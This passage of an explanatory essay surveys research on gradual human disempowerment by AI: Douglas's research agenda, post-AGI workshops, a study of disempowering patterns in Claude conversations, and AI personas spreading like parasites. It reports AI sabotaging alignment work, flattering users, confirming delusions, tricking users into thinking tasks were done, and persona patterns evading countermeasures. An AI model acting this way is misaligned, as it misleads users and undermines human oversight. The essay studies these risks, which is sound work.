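Davidson then tries to supply the missing steps. In his story, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival powers, and hundreds of smaller ones adapt their products. Slightly misaligned AI systems that do not seek power give their users an advantage. Those users come to believe things that excuse the arrangement, for example that AI deserves to pursue its own projects or that the distant future doesn't matter. They prefer AI that plays down the danger, and companies sell it to them. People who object use less AI and start fewer companies,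 so their share of the economy shrinks.

Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected. He thinks its weak point is that the AI has to stay slightly misaligned for years. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, and he thinks they would probably either fix the problem or be sabotaging the work, which is a more familiar danger. The story also depends on misaligned AI, whereas Douglas and his co-authors hold that people could lose control without it, a case they have not described in comparable detail.

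Any estimate of the odds is therefore a matter of personal judgement. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud's estimate of 70–80% can't be compared with this because it covers disaster by any route. Douglas gives no figure in either the paper or his research post.

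### Whether it would be bad

Barnett draws a different lesson from the English aristocracy. The aristocrats lost power as a class, but many lived no worse than before, and industrial growth made most other people better off. He argues that humans could fare similarly, trading peacefully with AI systems that have different goals and living on their property as retired people do today. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. Parents generally want their children to become independent, and Barnett thinks people should be willing to let AI do the same, provided the process is peaceful and lawful.

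The first part of this case depends on property rights, since people whose work had lost its value would have little to trade except their property. The aristocrats also lost power to other human beings, who needed food, land and clean air as much as they did, while AI systems might not need these things. The second part depends on whether AI can have experiences at all. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after everyone who could enjoy it has gone. If AI systems feel nothing, a world they run without people would be worthless by Barnett's own standard.

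Davidson has a more practical reason to welcome a handover. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that letting them make every major decision might one day seem as unwise as leaving such decisions to a ten-year-old. He concludes that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He judges a decision by whether it serves people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also value people's ability to choose their own future. They would regard the loss of that ability as enormous even if living standards never fell.

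Douglas says little about successionism, the view that AI should inherit the future. In his research post, he calls it a moral question "somewhat out of the scope of the paper" and mentions it mainly for completeness. He thinks further work on it is more likely than his other suggestions to do harm, because he expects the subject to become "a messy cultural battleground" soon. His caution is understandable, but he and his co-authors implicitly reject successionism in the paper by calling the permanent loss of human control an existential catastrophe.

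## What Douglas has done since: research projects, workshops and measurements

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy for gradual disempowerment but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. Much of Douglas's work since then has aimed to find the missing parts of such a plan.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measurement as one remedy. Economists already track the shares of income that go to labour and to capital, and the paper recommends counting AI's share separately. It also suggests tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend unsupervised, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex new laws are.

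Another remedy is to limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, stop AI systems from owning assets, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Companies gain more by evading costlier rules, and countries that keep their rules may fall behind those that drop them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes strengthening people's influence, for example through faster democratic procedures, better forecasting tools and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. Its last remedy, system-wide alignment, is still mostly an open question. Nobody has described convincingly how very capable AI could run much of society while people kept real influence over it.

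### The research agenda

In his May 2025 research post, Douglas turned these broad remedies into projects that others could start. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received.

The project Douglas most wished he had time for would study which measurable changes show that people are losing influence, and how to act on those measurements without making them useless. For example, if a law capped the share of a company's major decisions that AI could make, the company could pay someone to click "approve" on each one without deciding anything, and the official figure would stay under the cap. Some governments might also neglect such figures because they would gain from having less influential citizens. Douglas still wants such rules, and calls red tape "basically doomed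 in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". That position makes sense if the rules give people time to find something better, though he doesn't estimate how much time.

The historical projects would trace how power moved during earlier upheavals. Douglas's list includes Norway's oil wealth, the East India Company's rule in India, the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy, and Japan's Meiji Restoration of 1868. The Japanese case may be the closest parallel. The samurai were a hereditary warrior class who lived on stipends. The new government introduced conscription in 1873, and by 1877 it had ended the stipends, banned most samurai from wearing swords in public and crushed their last great revolt with a largely conscript army. The state therefore withdrew the samurai's privileges soon after it stopped needing them as soldiers. But former samurai ran that government,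 and many others became officials, teachers and police officers, which people could not do if AI did those jobs too.

Researchers can now simulate societies by letting hundreds of AI agents interact, which would give a different kind of evidence. Douglas wants to know which ideas spread among the agents and how well such groups escape a bad equilibrium, a harmful situation that lasts because nobody with the power to change it has a reason to. The results could help settle whether loyal AI diplomats would end an arms race or make it worse. They would be weaker evidence about human societies, since AI agents may not behave as people do.

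The most ambitious project is "civilisational alignment". Douglas sums up the whole problem as aligning civilisation while it still needs people and before its power grows much further. He thinks giving individuals more power is not enough, because societies also shape what individuals want. A healthy democracy has a constitution and courts, but it also has citizens who want to keep them. He would like a mathematical theory of agents made up of smaller agents, perhaps as an extension of game theory. One test would be whether it could explain why the US Constitution does not lead to centralised power.

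Douglas expects this to be extremely hard, and his best guess is that people will have to wait for early, aligned AGI to solve it. Davidson would leave most of the work for later, so their views are closer than their disagreement over timing suggests. But Douglas wants people to try in advance, while they still have influence.

He also wants developers to build AI that complements people instead of replacing them. Benchmarks could score a person and an AI system working together, which would give companies a target to compete on. But it is easier to train a model to trick users into thinking it did what they wanted than to train it to ask questions at the right moments, and tests with real users are expensive. Complementary AI may also protect human work only until AI stops benefiting from a human partner. In chess, people working with computers could beat the best programs in the mid-2000s,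 but today's programs gain little or nothing from human help.

Douglas had already begun one of the projects himself in May 2025, trying to work out how AI could help people govern themselves, including by acting as a neutral mediator. For instance, two countries that suspect each other of breaking an arms treaty could let one AI system inspect both sides' secrets and report only whether either had cheated. He thinks near-perfect bargaining through AI delegates would greatly reduce many of the dangers from AI, though not all of them. But what people get from a deal depends on what they can offer or withhold, so people whose work nobody needs could still end up with a bad settlement, even with a perfectly fair mediator.

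### Three workshops

Douglas described his main focus as finding futures that are good, coherent and feasible, and he has helped organise three workshops on the subject. Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit held the first in Vancouver on 14 July 2025. According to its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), the aim was to learn what roles people could play after AI surpasses them and which good equilibria, if any, would be stable. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute supported the workshop and later published *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

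Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a keynote called "Can Goodness Compete?" He imagined "locusts" that want to use all resources to copy themselves as fast as possible, and asked whether anyone with other aims could keep up. Schaeffer (2025) recorded several versions of this worry in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. One concerns "alignment taxes", the extra time it might take to develop AI that does what people want, or the extra money it might cost to run. Good values can themselves also be a handicap, because someone who refuses to lie gives up moves that a less scrupulous rival would make. In another version, competition makes everyone worse off, including the winners.

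In the long run, a group loses more from slower growth than from a one-time delay. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and each can grow by 20% a year. If one starts a year late, it will hold about 45% of the total from then on. If its principles instead slow its growth to 18% every year, its share falls to a tenth after about 131 years and keeps falling. A group can avoid some continuing disadvantages by saving now and spending later, but it can't postpone honesty until after it has won.

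Two other speakers disagreed about whether states face a race of this kind. Morgan MacInnes presented his work with Allan Dafoe on how competition can force states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. He argued that if there are only two states, they can reach an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare. This would be more reassuring if AI left the United States and China with no serious rivals than if many countries stayed in the race.

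Duvenaud left the workshop thinking that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path to a future that respects human interests. He wrote that the best available plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He hoped the workshop would make more people aware of this, but worried that it might instead give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

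In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) announced a second meeting for 3 December in San Diego. They asked participants to assume that AI will transform society and that people will be able to control or align it, and then to work out what happens next. Topics included how to share wealth in a politically stable way and what happens to culture once AI systems help create it.

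Douglas posted his own conclusions the following week. One, which he credited to Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, was that a proper global basic income would be enormously expensive. Paying everyone on Earth $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world economy now produces. A reader objected that AI would create so much wealth that even a small share of it would be enough. Douglas accepted that growth might eventually pay for the scheme, but thought there would be a fragile period first. A scheme set up early would have to survive the upheaval, but if governments waited, the people who needed it might have little leverage left.

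He also took up a point from Beren Millidge, whose argument about the English aristocracy the 2025 paper cites. Millidge observed that other animals share many human values, which suggests that different species tend to arrive at them. If competition tends to produce values that people would recognise, Carlsmith's question has a more hopeful answer. But evolution has also produced many parasites, so the next question is which conditions favour each outcome.

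Douglas thought the participants had begun to agree on useful ways to approach the problem, though nobody had a good answer to how the world could be pleasant for people after AGI. They seemed to him to grow more hopeful when they saw others working on the problem and gloomier when they thought about it themselves. Another participant was less impressed and said there had been little specific discussion of economics or politics, mostly because it is nobody's job to study these questions.

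The third workshop was planned for Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. The topics in its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), included how political systems could adapt once they no longer need people, and whether any equilibrium would preserve values that bring no competitive advantage. The workshop was to focus more than the earlier ones on AI systems themselves, including what would happen if they became independent economic actors. Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described slow failure, was due to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future". Some people in this field would prefer not to reach the world that the workshops try to plan for, and David Krueger was due to speak on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI".

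### Measuring what AI does to its users

The 2025 paper called for closer monitoring of how AI systems influence the people who use them, and Douglas helped produce a large early study of this influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma led the project and carried out the analysis. Douglas and Duvenaud supervised the project and helped write the paper. Sharma and Miles McCain listed Anthropic as their affiliation, so this was partly Anthropic's study of its own product.

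The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support clearing a forest might wrongly come to believe that it is scrubland, let an AI system talk them out of caring about it, or submit an AI-written public comment that misstates their view. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mainly measures potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could cause this harm.

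One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were no more than one level away. That is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its own summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, in January 2026:

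| Potential harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case of distorted beliefs, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government is pursuing them. In a severe case of distorted actions, a user might hand over many decisions in different parts of life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate of severely distorted beliefs would mean about 76,000 cases daily.

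Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

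Users usually asked for this kind of help, and they tended to like it. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. Developers use human ratings in training, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common such answers were.

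In the rated conversations, potential harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study also covers only one company's assistant, and because it analyzes each conversation separately, it cannot track a person over time.

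The study is weaker evidence about whole societies. Under its definition, someone could lose their job and all political influence and still count as empowered, as long as they understood their situation and acted on their own values. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the harm they measured. They suggest the two could be linked through work. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if their human members pass on AI's judgements as their own, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. The study did not measure whether this is happening.

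The ratings are more relevant to Douglas's argument. In his research post, he complained that some readers had reduced the thesis to competition. Technology can also strengthen one of a person's drives at the expense of the others, as some drugs do. Users who approve of an assistant that confirms their false beliefs are a small example of this, and competition did not force them to.

### Ideas that spread through AI

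Douglas published four roundups on gradual disempowerment between October 2025 and January 2026, the last subtitled "inference, monopolies, and AI Jesus". His posts then turned to the nature of AI systems. They include "The Artificial Self", a joint post from March 2026, and an experiment in April on whether AI personas can copy themselves.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas (2026) develops the 2025 paper's claim that harmful ideas could spread among AI systems without needing human hosts. He starts from "spiral personas", AI characters with a mystical style that Adele Lopez documented as they spread between users and models. Other writers had compared them to parasites, and Douglas asks what the comparison predicts. He argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that gets copied, while the character is only a symptom. A character could therefore be sincerely kind and still help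 spread something harmful.

In biology, how much a parasite harms its host depends partly on how it spreads. Douglas applies the same reasoning to AI:

| How the pattern spreads | What it needs from the user | Expected harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | To stay well enough to keep coming back | Lower |
| A user who promotes it online | To stay well enough to post | Higher |
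| Text that later models train on | To upload the text | Potentially the highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | Unclear, but nothing favours sparing people |

He predicted that distinct strains would emerge for different routes within about a year, and that patterns would evolve to evade any countermeasures within months. He would count it against the theory if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, or if single personas used many routes at once. That deadline has now arrived, and checking the prediction would require a new survey like Lopez's. Douglas allowed that strains might need longer to separate if few people were affected, which makes a negative result harder to interpret. He added that the theory would then not be much use for prediction.

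### Who AI should obey

In *The Machines Lack Honour*, Douglas (2026) asks what people and AI systems owe each other. He thinks the public debate leaves out a coherent position, which is that AI systems might suffer and that this might sometimes be acceptable. He does not defend that position, but says many researchers seem to hold it without admitting it. He would rather have a model that is honestly sad than dishonestly happy, and he considers "AI welfare" too narrow a concern because it leaves out dignity, virtue and honour.

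He mainly criticizes Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. He borrows a story from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek about two parents who want their child to visit a grandmother. A strict father orders the child to go, while a permissive parent says the child is free to choose but makes clear that a loving child would want to go. The permissive parent leaves the child less freedom, because the child must also want to obey and can no longer complain about being ordered. Douglas sees the same problem when a company asks an AI system to accept correction and also to hold the right values sincerely. Anthropic promises in return to explain its reasoning and listen to disagreement, but Douglas argues that the company's main obligation to Claude is to be good itself.

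Douglas would like AI systems to accept human control out of honour, as loyal servants of institutions that deserve loyalty. One reader asked when such loyalty is a virtue, and Douglas conceded that the essay had more questions than answers. His earlier work makes this question more pressing, because if institutions treat people worse once they no longer need them, those institutions may also stop deserving loyalty, and an honourable AI would need some way to recognise when that had happened.

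That makes democratic oversight important to his position. In comments on LessWrong, Douglas has suggested that making the public "reasonable enough" to oversee AI might be easier than making AI "aligned enough", and that people have neglected the first task partly for lack of capacity. He thinks cooperation would become much easier if people had strong reasons to trust AI systems in limited roles, such as neutral arbitrators. He is less hopeful about dealing with problems only as they appear. He expects 2028 to be a pivotal year, but thinks much of the work that year may be overdue already. He feels people are "losing leverage over time".
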